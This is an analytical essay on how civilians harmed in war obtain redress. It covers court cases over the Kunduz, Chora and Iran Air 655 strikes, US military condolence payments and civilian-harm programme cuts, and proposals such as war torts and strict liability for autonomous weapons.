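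Hanan also took a case to the European Court of Human Rights, but only about the criminal investigation. In February 2021 the court ruled that Germany had a duty to investigate the deaths, partly because it alone could prosecute its soldiers. The judges criticised Klein's involvement in early inquiries into his own order, but held unanimously that the investigation as a whole had been adequate. ECCHR's *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), a statement from a Berlin human rights organisation, called the outcome disappointing but welcomed the finding that such investigations must meet the convention's standards. The ruling gives families a right to a proper inquiry, but that right does not entitle them to compensation.

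### Chora

The Dutch case began two years before Kunduz. In June 2007, a large Taliban force attacked the Chora valley in southern Afghanistan, and Dutch troops decided to stay and fight. Early on 17 June, after the fighting had eased, aircraft bombed a walled family compound three times within 33 minutes. The Dutch had numbered it quala 4131. One of the men who later sued lost his wife, two daughters, three sons and a daughter-in-law.

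On 23 November 2022, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the bombing was unlawful and ordered the state to pay damages. The ICRC's *The Netherlands, Fighting in the Chora District (Afghanistan)* includes a translation of the judgment. Dutch civil law treats the violation of a legal duty, including the state's international duties, as a wrong, so the claimants did not need a right to compensation under international law. The Lieber Institute's *Dutch Judgment on IHL Compliance in Chora District, Afghanistan* (2022) notes that it was unusual for a court to decide a domestic tort case that depended on the rules of war.

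Like the German judges, the Dutch court asked what a reasonable commander could have decided with the information he had. But it expected the state to explain why he had considered a home a military target. The state could show only that enemy fire had come from the area around the compound about 20 and 15 hours before the bombing. Its lawyers conceded that this was not enough. They suggested that someone had probably received newer intelligence about Taliban commanders hiding inside, but could not say what it was or when it had arrived.

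The court therefore had to assume that the commander lacked sufficient grounds. It did not find that the compound was civilian, and it expressly gave no opinion on whether anyone had committed a war crime. According to Airwars' *The Bombing of Quala 4131* (2024), the defence ministry said that vital evidence must have been lost or destroyed, while the families' lawyers argued that it had probably never existed. The court did not have to decide which was true, because the state would lose either way.

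This approach gives an army a reason to keep good records. In the Kunduz case, Germany had radio recordings, thermal images and witnesses to support Klein's account. If the families had to prove what the commander knew, an army could benefit from losing its files, which the families could never have seen.

The Dutch government announced in February 2023 that it would not appeal, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court, Applying IHL, Delivers Civil Judgment for Victims*. The claimants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, reported in *No appeal against judgment concerning bombing of Chora June 2007* that the judgment had become final but the amount of compensation had not yet been set. An earlier ex gratia payment had not prevented the claim.

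Chora shows that a domestic court can award compensation for a breach of humanitarian law, but it is a narrow precedent. No higher court reviewed its reasoning. The judges also based the state's burden of explanation on the facts of the case, in which a home was deliberately attacked hours after the battle had died down. An army that bombed a house while under fire from it might not have to explain as much.

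### The airliner and the makers of Aegis

The American case is closest to a dispute over military AI, because the victims' families also sued the companies that built the weapon system. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the computerised air-defence system Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The crew mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

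Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 accused the Navy of negligence and the manufacturers of the Aegis system of designing it badly. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims. The court held that judges could hear such a case despite its political and military subject, because American courts had reviewed wartime decisions before and awarding damages would not require them to direct a battle.

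The obstacle was sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress has consented to many negligence suits, but not to those arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". The judges held that a significant armed conflict counts as war even if Congress has not declared it. They read the same exception into a separate law on naval vessels.

The exception applies however badly the military behaves. The court said the result would have been the same if the Navy had shot down the airliner on purpose. A German or Dutch judge has to ask whether the commander took enough care, but a US judge does not.

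The court gave three main reasons for the exception. Congress did not want soldiers to hesitate in combat for fear of lawsuits. It would make little sense to compensate the few victims of negligence when war harms so many innocent people deliberately. And few Americans would want to punish servicemen for harm they caused while protecting their own lives.

The first reason has some force, but the government, not the sailors, would have paid the damages, which weakens both the first reason and the third. The second reason is odd, because the fact that many victims go uncompensated is at least as good an argument for helping more of them as for helping none.

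The court also protected the manufacturers, although they had no sovereign immunity. It reasoned that in combat neither the government nor its contractors owe a duty of care to the people against whom the military directs force, and that allowing the claim would have created such a duty indirectly. The judges left open a different analysis if the crew had known the plane was civilian, but then the relatives could hardly have blamed a design defect. A family who believed faulty software had caused a strike would face the same barrier in any court that followed this ruling.

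As a state, Iran was able to sue the United States at the International Court of Justice, and it later obtained a settlement. Through their government, Iranian citizens received compensation that they could not win on their own.

### The register for Ukraine

States can also agree to let victims file claims directly. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up the Register of Damage for Ukraine in The Hague. People who have lost a relative, a limb or a home because of Russia's invasion can submit a claim with evidence through a Ukrainian government website. The register only records claims. In December 2025 more than thirty states signed a convention to create a separate commission to decide them. Russia has not joined, and it is unclear who will pay the compensation.

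*Beyond retribution*, an article on reparations and peace, argues that only a political decision by states can give individuals a right to claim reparation for violations of humanitarian law, and that a mechanism for Ukraine might be an important precedent. The court cases support the first point. Hanan had a sympathetic case and good lawyers, but the judges would not create a right that governments had not agreed to.

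The register may also ease the requirement of a breach. It covers damage from Russia's "internationally wrongful acts", and the UN General Assembly has counted the invasion itself among these. A family might therefore be able to claim for a death in a strike that obeyed the rules on targeting, because the invasion was unlawful. The UN commission that handled claims after Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait worked on this basis and paid out about 52 billion dollars, mostly from Iraqi oil revenue.

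This helps only the victims of an aggressor. The troops at Kunduz and Chora were in Afghanistan with the Security Council's authorisation, so their presence was not itself a wrong for which the families could claim. The Ukrainian register covers only damage that Russia causes on Ukrainian territory. If a Ukrainian drone killed a lorry driver in Russia by mistake, his family could not use the register.

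## How armed forces investigate and pay for civilian harm

Civilians seldom win reparation in court, so most who receive anything after a strike get it from the armed forces that harmed them. The United States discloses more about its system than most countries because Congress requires the Pentagon to report every year on the civilians its operations kill and injure. Suppose the loitering munition that misclassified a lorry as a radar vehicle was American, and the driver's widow wants an explanation and money to live on.

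### From a report to a finding

The widow's case would follow Instruction 3000.17, which the Pentagon issued in December 2023. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), which covers 2025, describes the procedure. Soldiers, journalists, charities and relatives can report a death, and each regional command must keep a "civilian harm assessment cell" to collect the reports. The cell needs the date, time and exact place, and some indication that people were hurt and that an American operation may have caused the harm. That last item is the hardest for the widow to provide, because she may not know whose munition it was.

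The cell first compares her report with records of American operations around that time and place. If nothing matches, the cell can recommend dropping the case. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2024, US Africa Command closed five reports that year, four because it could not match them to any attack.

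If there is a match, people who took no direct part in the strike assess it. They look at surveillance video, intelligence, social media and anything charities send them, and may interview witnesses. They have to decide whether an American operation "more likely than not" harmed civilians. A commander then approves their report, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation, which can also examine possible misconduct.

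This test is much easier for the widow to meet than a court's, because she does not have to show that anyone broke the law. But the command is assessing its own side's conduct, and if she disagrees with the result, she can only send new information and hope the command reopens the case. A revised finding can take years. In 2025 Africa Command concluded that a strike near El Burr in Somalia in April 2018 had killed a teenage boy, as well as the mother and daughter whose deaths it had already acknowledged. The Intercept (2024) reported that the military had never referred to the mother and daughter by name.

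Assessors also often work from a distance. The Pentagon found that three air strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. The assessors did not interview witnesses or visit the sites, because the area was contested. The Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counted at least 238 dead and 467 injured in the whole campaign, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026). Part of the difference may come from 15 other incidents that the military was still assessing.

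The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. The same Pentagon report lists no civilian casualties from the 2025 attacks on boats that the government alleged were carrying drugs, although The Intercept counts more than 120 civilians killed in them. Even a careful investigation will not help a family if the military has already classified the dead man as a fighter.

### What American law allows the military to pay

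If an American supply truck returning to base had crashed into the lorry, the widow could claim under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942. Military claims commissions use this law to compensate foreigners, usually up to $100,000, for deaths, injuries and damage that US forces cause outside combat. It therefore gives her nothing for a munition that hit the lorry by mistake in combat.

Commanders have long filled this gap with small payments of their own. The United States has made them in every significant military operation since the Korean War, according to *An Examination of U.S. Military Payments to Civilians Harmed During Conflict* (Gluck, 2020). In Iraq and Afghanistan in the mid-2000s, the normal limit for these "condolence payments" was $2,500 per death.

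In December 2019, Congress replaced the old arrangement with Section 1213 of that year's defence act, which authorised up to $3 million a year for ex gratia payments, with no geographic limits. The *Reference Guide* from the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), which campaigns for people harmed in war, sets out these terms. The authority originally ran until the end of 2022, but Congress has extended it.

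Under the Department of Defense's June 2020 *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians*, the main purpose of the payments is to win and keep the support of local people where American forces operate. Commanders may not use them to compensate anyone for a loss, and making an offer is not an admission of legal obligation.

Under these rules, an authorised local commander could offer the widow up to $5,000, and a more senior commander could offer up to $15,000. The regional commander or someone he designates must approve anything higher. An offer should normally come within 90 days of the strike. Before making it, the commander takes legal advice, checks that she is "friendly to the United States" and considers whether the payment would improve relations with her neighbours. He must refuse if the population of the area as a whole is at war with the United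 States, or if hostile groups are likely to seize or tax the money.

Gluck notes that this rule appears to exclude people who live under a hostile group against their will. That is a serious flaw, because American aircraft mostly bomb places that hostile groups control. The worry behind the rule is reasonable, since cash handed out in Islamic State territory could have bought weapons. But the military could keep an offer open until the family can collect the money safely, or pay a hospital directly.

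The regulations require a written record of every offer a commander approves, but not of a decision against making one. A command that received funds and made no offers in a quarter must give only a general explanation, so a widow who is offered nothing may never learn why.

### What the Pentagon has paid

From 2015 to 2019 the military made 1,580 payments worth just under $4.9 million, according to Gluck's analysis of Pentagon data. All but six went to Afghans. The number of payments per year rose from 40 to 611, while the average payment fell from $5,176 to $2,527. These figures overstate what victims of American fire received, because they include "hero" payments to the families of people killed by the enemy while supporting US or allied forces. The military made 290 hero payments in 2018.

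Then the payments almost stopped, just as the new fund became available.

| Year | Civilian deaths the Pentagon first reported for the year | Ex gratia payments made that year | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 23 | 0 | $3 million |
| 2021 | 12 | 1 | $3 million |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | $3 million |
| 2023 | 1 | 2 | $3 million |
| 2024 | 2 | None reported | $3 million |
| 2025 | 153 | None reported | $3 million |

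Even if each of the three payments from 2020 to 2023 was $15,000, the total would be $45,000 of the $12 million Congress had authorised.

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021 explains some of the later decline, but not the fall from 611 payments to none in 2020, when American troops were still there. Stars and Stripes' *Democratic lawmakers slam Pentagon over its annual civilian casualty report* (2021) records that two members of Congress criticised the Pentagon over the 2020 figure. A spokesman told The Intercept only that "numerous factors can affect a commander's decision". In 2022, the Pentagon paid nobody despite "numerous requests from survivors", according to CIVIC (2024).

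After each of the three Yemen strikes, the Pentagon decided that ex gratia payment was "not appropriate" but gave no reasons. The most likely reason is that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area, might have taken the money. That explanation does not fit the strike of 28 April 2025 very well. The strike killed 68 people at a migrant detention centre, many of them Ethiopians with relatives in Ethiopia, far outside Houthi control.

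The Pentagon could have paid $15,000 from the fund for each of the 153 dead, about $2.3 million in all, and still had about $2,900 left for each of the 243 injured.

American civilian agencies used to do more. In 2019 Congress gave the US Agency for International Development (USAID) $10 million to help Afghan victims of the war and $7.5 million for Iraqis. The money was for medical care, household goods and repairs to homes and businesses. Gluck points out that USAID did not choose recipients based on their usefulness to the military. The government closed the agency in 2025.

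### The 2022 plan and the staff cuts

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A year later the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. Much of the plan concerned preventing harm, but the Pentagon also promised victims more than cash. According to the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* for 2023, commanders would consult the people affected and choose from responses that included public or private acknowledgement, medical care, repairs, clearing unexploded bombs and commemorative events.

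The department never finished the plan. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that it had mostly completed seven of the eleven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had fully met none by the end of September 2025. Some of the delay predates the present leadership. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

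Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then dismantled most of the civilian protection programme. Early in 2025 he asked senior commanders whether to cut its staff by 65 per cent, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish it. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Hegseth cut deeper than any of them had wanted, reducing a staff of just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time. At Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, the programme's staff fell from 16 people to one, or from ten to one by other accounts.

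The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects data, shrank from 40 people to nine. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report on the centre. The centre scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could help the remaining staff search faster, but it will presumably have fewer records to search. Officials told Turse that these staff may not investigate major incidents.

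These cuts affect redress directly because payment depends on first establishing what happened. Central Command's one specialist inherited the 15 open Yemen cases, and the war with Iran has added many more. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) mentions scores of incidents that deserve at least an initial review, though many may be Israeli strikes. Months after two American missiles killed more than 150 people at a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

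The inspector general warned in May 2026 that the department may no longer comply with Instruction 3000.17, a policy that federal law requires it to have. He recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that it was needed. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

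The inspector general's "may" is probably the safer wording. The law requires the department to have a policy and to operate the centre, and a staff of nine arguably meets the second requirement. Wes Bryant, who ran the centre's assessments until the department pushed him out, told Turse that Hegseth's team kept "a thread of the program" mostly so it could say it was following the law.

The programme may partly recover. In April 2026 the under secretary, Elbridge Colby, proposed restoring it to 70 full-time staff and wrote that this would be enough to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. Hegseth had not signed the proposal by the end of August.

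### The Iran Air settlement

A victim's chances of redress improve greatly when a government takes up the case, as Iran did after the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. The Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. Eight days after the attack, the White House said it would offer the families ex gratia payments, but maintained that the ship had acted in lawful self-defence.

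Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. Two months later the United States offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full-time and $100,000 for each of the others. Some families of foreign passengers accepted. Iran refused the offer, and American courts later dismissed the lawsuits that relatives filed there.

The two governments settled in February 1996, before the international court had decided whether it could hear the case. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. Of this, $61.8 million was for the families of 248 Iranian victims, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim, which implies 164 wage earners and 84 others. The remaining $70 million settled unrelated claims between the two countries. The United States expressed deep regret but admitted no liability, and Iran withdrew its case.

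Iran's refusal of the 1989 offer gained the families less than the figures suggest. American prices had since risen by about a quarter, so the $300,000 paid for each victim with a job was worth slightly less than the $250,000 first offered. Only the families of victims without jobs received more in real terms, and all the families waited seven and a half years. No one lost his career over the deaths, and in 1990 the Navy gave the ship's captain a medal for his period in command.

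Still, $300,000 was 120 times the $2,500 that an Iraqi family could expect a decade later. The United States denied liability in both cases, but Iran had a pending lawsuit and other claims to bargain with, which Iraqi families did not.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Israel

Britain has paid about £32 million in more than 6,600 cases of civilian harm in Iraq and Afghanistan. Its defence ministry treats these payments as covering losses for which it would be liable under English law, so in principle they are not gifts. Local claims offices handled most of the cases, but people who sued in Britain generally received much more. The payments also reached far more victims than the criminal courts did, since courts martial convicted only six British personnel of offences against local people in the two wars.

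The sums could be tiny. In 2021, Action on Armed Violence, a London research charity, went through the ministry's records for Afghanistan and found payments for 289 deaths totalling £688,000, an average of £2,380 per death. One family received £104.17 for a death and property damage combined.

The Dutch government has preferred to pay communities. In June 2015 its F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, killing at least 85 civilians and damaging or destroying some 6,000 houses. The government acknowledged its role only after journalists exposed it in 2019. It then gave €4.4 million to international organisations for rebuilding in the town. In April 2025 it apologised and adopted a policy for future operations, including an online portal where civilians can ask for redress. The policy is an improvement, but survivors of the Hawija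 strike were still in court seeking individual compensation.

Israel allows Palestinians to sue the state for some wrongs by its soldiers, but a 1952 law exempts "combat action", and parliament has widened that exemption several times. A 2012 amendment bars residents of any territory the government declares hostile from suing even over harm outside combat, such as a traffic accident. This makes it broader than the American combat exclusion. Israel applied the amendment to Gaza in 2014, and its Supreme Court upheld the bar in 2022 in the case of a boy whom soldiers had shot near his home.

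### Is an ex gratia payment worth having?

A payment from a commander greatly helps the driver's widow because nobody has to prove a breach. A court would give her nothing if the strike was lawful or a reasonable mistake, but a commander could give her $5,000 within weeks, enough for a funeral and some months of food. The Chora families waited 15 years for their judgment from a Dutch court.

Armies can benefit from paying the civilians they harm. Daniel Silverman, a political scientist, found in a 2020 study of Iraq that condolence payments helped to reduce the insurgent violence that tends to follow civilian deaths. This is a good reason to pay generously during a long occupation, but a weak one when an air force bombs people from a distance and does not need their goodwill.

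The problem with payments designed to serve a military purpose is that two families with the same loss can receive very different sums, or one can receive nothing.

| Payment | Sum per death |
|---|---|
| Britain in Afghanistan, average | £2,380 |
| United States in Iraq and Afghanistan, normal ceiling in the mid-2000s | $2,500 |
| United States since 2020, local commander's limit | $5,000 |
| United States after a soldier massacred villagers in Kandahar, 2012 | About $50,000 |
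| United States, Iran Air Flight 655 | $150,000 or $300,000 |

The government paid the most in the cases that embarrassed it most. A fixed payment scale, with written reasons for every refusal, would remove much of this unfairness without requiring anyone to admit liability.

The widow would not learn from it who was responsible, and knowing may matter to her as much as the money. Researchers from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Utrecht University and an Iraqi charity interviewed 119 people affected by the Hawija bombing for a 2022 report. Many wanted an apology and compensation for their own losses, which the town's rebuilding projects had not provided. The Chora families had already received ex gratia money when they sued.

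Interviews like these leave out people who do not want to talk. After an American air strike killed two men near Al Hillah in Iraq in December 2023, the military asked a charity to help it offer their families a payment. Both families replied that they wanted no further contact about the incident.

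## Whether AI makes redress harder to obtain

Suppose a loitering munition kills a lorry driver because its software mistook the crane on his lorry for a radar. Nobody intended to kill him, and the crew was not reckless. Many philosophers and campaigners expect autonomous weapons to cause deaths like this, for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and call the result a responsibility gap or an accountability gap. Whether this gap also keeps the driver's family from getting an explanation or a payment is a separate question.

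### The argument that nobody answers

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people who build or operate a learning machine can no longer predict what it will do, so they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons. He argued that a war cannot be just unless someone can be held responsible for the wrongful deaths in it. Since he thought that neither the machine, the commander nor the programmer could be, he concluded that armies should not use these weapons. Human Rights Watch made a legal version of the argument in its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, as part of its case for banning them.

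In the lorry case, the argument has four steps:

1. The machine cannot answer, because it has no mind to blame and punishment would mean nothing to it.
2. The commander cannot answer, because he could not foresee that it would attack this lorry.
3. The programmer cannot answer, because she did not intend the attack and could not predict it either.
4. There is nobody else, so nobody answers.

Almost everyone accepts that a munition cannot be held responsible for harm, and this is true of every weapon. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler points out that a rifle or a cruise missile has no intentions, and that intent has always belonged to the people who authorise and use force. A machine's inability to bear responsibility leaves a gap only if those people are not responsible either.

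The claim about the commander is weaker. International humanitarian law already requires him to have a reasonable idea of what a weapon will do where he uses it. Launching one whose behaviour he cannot predict is itself wrong. Filler compares him to a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin when it happened.

This reply does not apply to a commander who took proper care. Suppose tests showed that the munition attacks a wrong vehicle once in 500 missions. He can foresee that rate but not the attack on this lorry, and he may have good reason to accept the risk. A criminal court would probably acquit him, because a war crime requires wilful conduct, which usually means intent or recklessness (Crootof, *War Torts*, 2016). Prosecutors would also struggle to charge him as a superior, because superiors answer for crimes that their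 subordinates commit, and a munition cannot commit a crime. Losing his command would penalise him but would not compensate the family.

Crootof cites a study of military robots which found that teams of programmers write programs with millions of lines of code, and that no member knows the whole program. This makes it hard to say who should have foreseen an error. A programmer can still be at fault for a death she did not intend. If her team's tests had shown the software confusing cranes with radars and she released it anyway, she was at least careless. But carelessness is rarely a war crime, and she may have left the company years before the strike.

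The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answered Sparrow differently in 2016. They argued that the crucial moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for each death. People already think this way about bridges, accepting that one built to a sensible standard may still collapse without anyone necessarily being guilty. That seems right about guilt, but the victims of the collapse would still expect compensation.

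The last step fails because it leaves out the state. It also overlooks how often no one is held accountable when people make the decisions. After the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, the Navy publicly punished no one, yet the victims' families eventually received money. Autonomous weapons may make deaths for which no individual is guilty more common, but armed forces were causing such deaths, and sometimes paying compensation for them, long before AI.

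### The state answers for its weapons

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it under international law and breaches one of its obligations. A commander's decisions are attributable to his state because the army is one of its organs, whether he orders a soldier to fire or launches a munition that finds its own targets. Pacholska adds that this general test does not depend on anyone's state of mind, although a particular obligation may.

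She tests the point with a second version of her story about the fleeing villagers, in which the base's defence system fires by itself, without sentries confirming what it has detected. She finds that the state clearly committed a breach, because its forces left out a feasible check on the target. Some scholars had argued that a state cannot be responsible for a fully autonomous machine that it does not directly control. She replies that the wrongful act was the commander's decision to use the machine.

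Even *Mind the Gap* accepted that state responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state using the weapon, as Pacholska notes. Victims may therefore still be able to obtain redress when no individual can be found guilty. The driver's widow may well want to see someone punished, but she does not need a conviction to receive money, medical care for an injured passenger or an apology. The older obstacles remain, above all the rule that a claim under international law usually belongs to her government.

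A complex weapon might pass its legal review and still malfunction in a situation just like those in its tests. If the state were then held responsible through the commander's conduct, the commander could face disciplinary or criminal charges, which Pacholska thinks would be unfair. She proposes that international law could treat a future fully autonomous weapon as an "agent" of the state, which would make the state directly responsible for what the weapon does. No court has applied the law this way, and she does not suggest that the weapon would bear responsibility.

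This would attribute the machine's act to the state, but the family would still have to show a breach. On Pacholska's own reading, an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule of distinction. A machine's mistake is neither honest nor dishonest, so a court would have to either return to what the people involved knew or hold machines to a stricter rule than soldiers.

### When the error is nobody's fault

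Pacholska's reading of honest mistakes also covers the first version of her story, in which the sentries confirm the threat and the commander approves the shooting. She considers it legally irrelevant whether the false information came from the most advanced AI or from the sentries, as long as the commander did everything feasible to check it.

She bases this reading partly on a 2017 ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, in which the High Court in London described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have also interpreted the rule as requiring intent for a violation. If she is right, this gap in the law existed before AI, but AI may cause it to affect many more families.

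An army might also call the driver's death a technical error, a kind of harm that lawyers do not traditionally count as a breach. Pacholska separates a simple mechanical malfunction, which usually excuses the state, from an overlooked design failure, for which the state may be responsible because it has a duty to review new weapons. Unlike a missile with a jammed fin, a munition that mistakes a crane for a radar has no broken part, and its software is applying what it learned in training. Its mistake looks much more like a design failure, and Pacholska warns against treating every AI malfunction as a technical error.

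Mauri (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, distinguishes between misuse, carelessness and what he calls "false positives". An army misuses a weapon if, for example, it uses one suited to underwater warfare in a city. It is careless if it should have known about a malfunction and did not prevent it. Existing law holds the state responsible in both cases. In a false positive, the weapon attacks civilians even though the state properly tested it, planned the operation and supervised it. Mauri accepts that existing law leaves a gap here.

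The size of the gap depends on how readily courts accept that a mistake was reasonable. Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, argue that few if any civilian deaths from American drone strikes should be excused on this ground. In their view, a mistake does not excuse someone if it came from too little concern for the people at risk. They also object to judging each person separately. Many people contribute to a strike, each with only part of the information, so it may be that none of them knew civilians were there. Software that labels targets would add another contribution, one that none of the people involved can fully explain.

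"Few if any" seems too sweeping for single strikes, but the argument is persuasive for a series of them. An army may reasonably be surprised the first time a munition confuses a crane with a radar, but not the fourth time, when three earlier errors have warned it. A court should therefore ask what the armed forces as a whole knew, including from other units' error reports, and not only what the commander knew.

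### Suing the company

The family might instead sue the company that made the munition. In the United States, that claim would probably fail, because the ruling in the Iranian airliner case also protected the weapon's makers.

American contractors have another defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988 in a case about a Marine helicopter co-pilot. He drowned after a crash because his escape hatch opened outwards, against the water pressure. The court held that a supplier is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

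These conditions are easier to apply to a hatch than to a trained model. A contract can set a maximum error rate, but nobody writes a precise specification for how a neural network should distinguish cranes from radars. A family could argue that the government never approved the feature that caused the driver's death, or that the supplier knew the model confused the two and didn't disclose it. The family would still have to overcome the airliner ruling first.

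Human Rights Watch points to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say companies should avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflicts. A family cannot enforce these principles in court. It would also be unfair to blame a company for failing to switch off a model in use, since the president's June 2026 memorandum bars suppliers to the US military from withdrawing a model on their own. A company can still warn the army about a fault, and making it liable for staying silent would give it a reason to speak up.

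A claim against the state alone would be simpler for the family. Crootof suggests the state should stand in for everyone who designed, built, programmed and deployed the weapon. The state could then recover money from a careless supplier under the contract, with access to files that the family will probably never see.

### Liability without fault

When nobody could have prevented an accident by taking care, the victim bears the cost under a negligence rule, but whoever caused the accident pays under strict liability.

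Crootof's 2016 article proposes strict liability for states that use autonomous weapons. She calls the wrongs it would cover "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages. Her main reasons are that these weapons are dangerous however carefully people use them, and that victims would find it nearly impossible to prove who was at fault. Strict liability also affects how often an army uses the weapon, because each extra mission adds to the damages it can expect to pay. Under a negligence rule, a careful army pays nothing however many missions it flies.

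Crootof's 2016 proposal requires a serious violation of humanitarian law, so lawyers could still argue that a reasonable mistake falls outside it. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) would remove that obstacle by making states pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful acts.

Mauri's "killer pays" principle is narrower. He takes the name from the "polluter pays" principle and the model from the 1972 convention on damage by space objects. If a satellite falls on a house, the state that launched it must pay without proof of fault, because the people in the house took no part in the risky activity. If two satellites collide in orbit, liability depends on fault, because both owners chose the risk. Like the people in the house, the lorry driver took no part in the risky activity.

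| | War torts, 2016 | War torts, 2022 | "Killer pays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state that fields the weapon | The state whose act of war causes the harm | The state that uses the weapon |
| For what | Serious violations by autonomous weapons, without proof of fault | Civilian harm from lawful or unlawful acts | Wrong attacks by autonomous weapons that are nobody's fault |
| Before which body | Ideally a special tribunal, with national courts as well | A permanent international institution | A claims commission, or national courts |
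| Who brings the claim | States, victims or an independent representative | Victims | Victims |

The independent representative would act like a public prosecutor for civil claims, able to sue for people who lack the money or whose government prefers to stay silent. Reisman (2013), in *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict*, notes that human rights law and investment law already let victims claim for themselves. A widow whose husband was killed by an army usually cannot claim in her own name, although a foreign company often can when a government seizes its factory.

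Mauri also considers extending existing law instead of writing a treaty. Similarly, in *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020), a case about a school shooting, the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland should have confiscated the gunman's lawfully held weapon, although the authorities had not known of any immediate threat to the victims. Mauri thinks that applying such reasoning to weapons in war would put too much strain on the law. This approach also would not cover the United States, Israel, China and Russia, which do not accept the jurisdiction of courts like this one.

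An obvious objection to strict liability is its cost. Suppose an army flies 1,000 missions and one in 500 kills a civilian, however careful the army is. At $300,000 per death, the sum agreed for each wage earner on the Iranian airliner, it would owe $600,000 for the two deaths, or $600 a mission. Most guided munitions cost far more than that. A long war could produce a very large bill, but if the state doesn't pay it, the families bear the loss, as they do now.

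An army that can pay for its mistakes may try less hard to avoid them. Mauri replies that payment would not exempt a careless state from the ordinary rules on responsibility, because his compensation scheme covers only cases without fault. But the claims commission would then have to decide whether there was fault, which a family cannot easily prove. It would be better for the commission to pay the family first and argue with the state about fault afterwards.

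The enemy could also change its behaviour. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate?* that a rule close to strict liability would probably disrupt the balance of interests in the law of war. Fighters might park their radars among lorries to increase the compensation the attacker owes. But they already have reasons to hide among civilians, and the law already forbids using civilians as shields. Crootof would let a state defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk, a defence that would not defeat a claim by a driver on an ordinary road.

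States' refusal to accept liability is the most serious practical problem. Mauri admits that the first states to use autonomous weapons might not join the treaty he proposes. Crootof reports that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for cross-border environmental damage, but few have entered into force. Even the space convention has hardly been used. When a Soviet satellite came down in Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and did not expressly accept liability.

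Crootof hoped in 2016 that states disliked moral blame more than paying, since many made voluntary payments to victims. But the Pentagon has made hardly any such payments since 2020, although Congress authorised them, and a government that rarely pays voluntarily is unlikely to sign a treaty requiring it to pay. National schemes look more promising because each needs the support of only one parliament. The guests on the LawPod podcast episode *AI, Accountability, and Civilian Harm* discuss a scheme for Britain that would provide prompt acknowledgement and amends.

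It is also hard to justify strict liability for autonomous weapons alone. The family of someone killed by an ordinary shell has lost just as much, and Hathaway and Squires (2026) observe in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that international law often gives such families nothing. An army could also easily evade a special rule by adding an operator who presses "confirm" every time, so that the weapon no longer counts as autonomous. The rule would also not cover decision-support software, because people decide whether to attack the targets it suggests.

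The wider version of war torts avoids these problems. *Tort Liability in Warfare* (2024) supports it indirectly by arguing that the usual policy reasons do not justify states' near-blanket immunity for losses in war. But the wider version would cost states much more, so they have more reason to resist it. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) still prefers a general system to one-off bodies like the claims commission for Ukraine, which help only specific and politically popular groups of victims.

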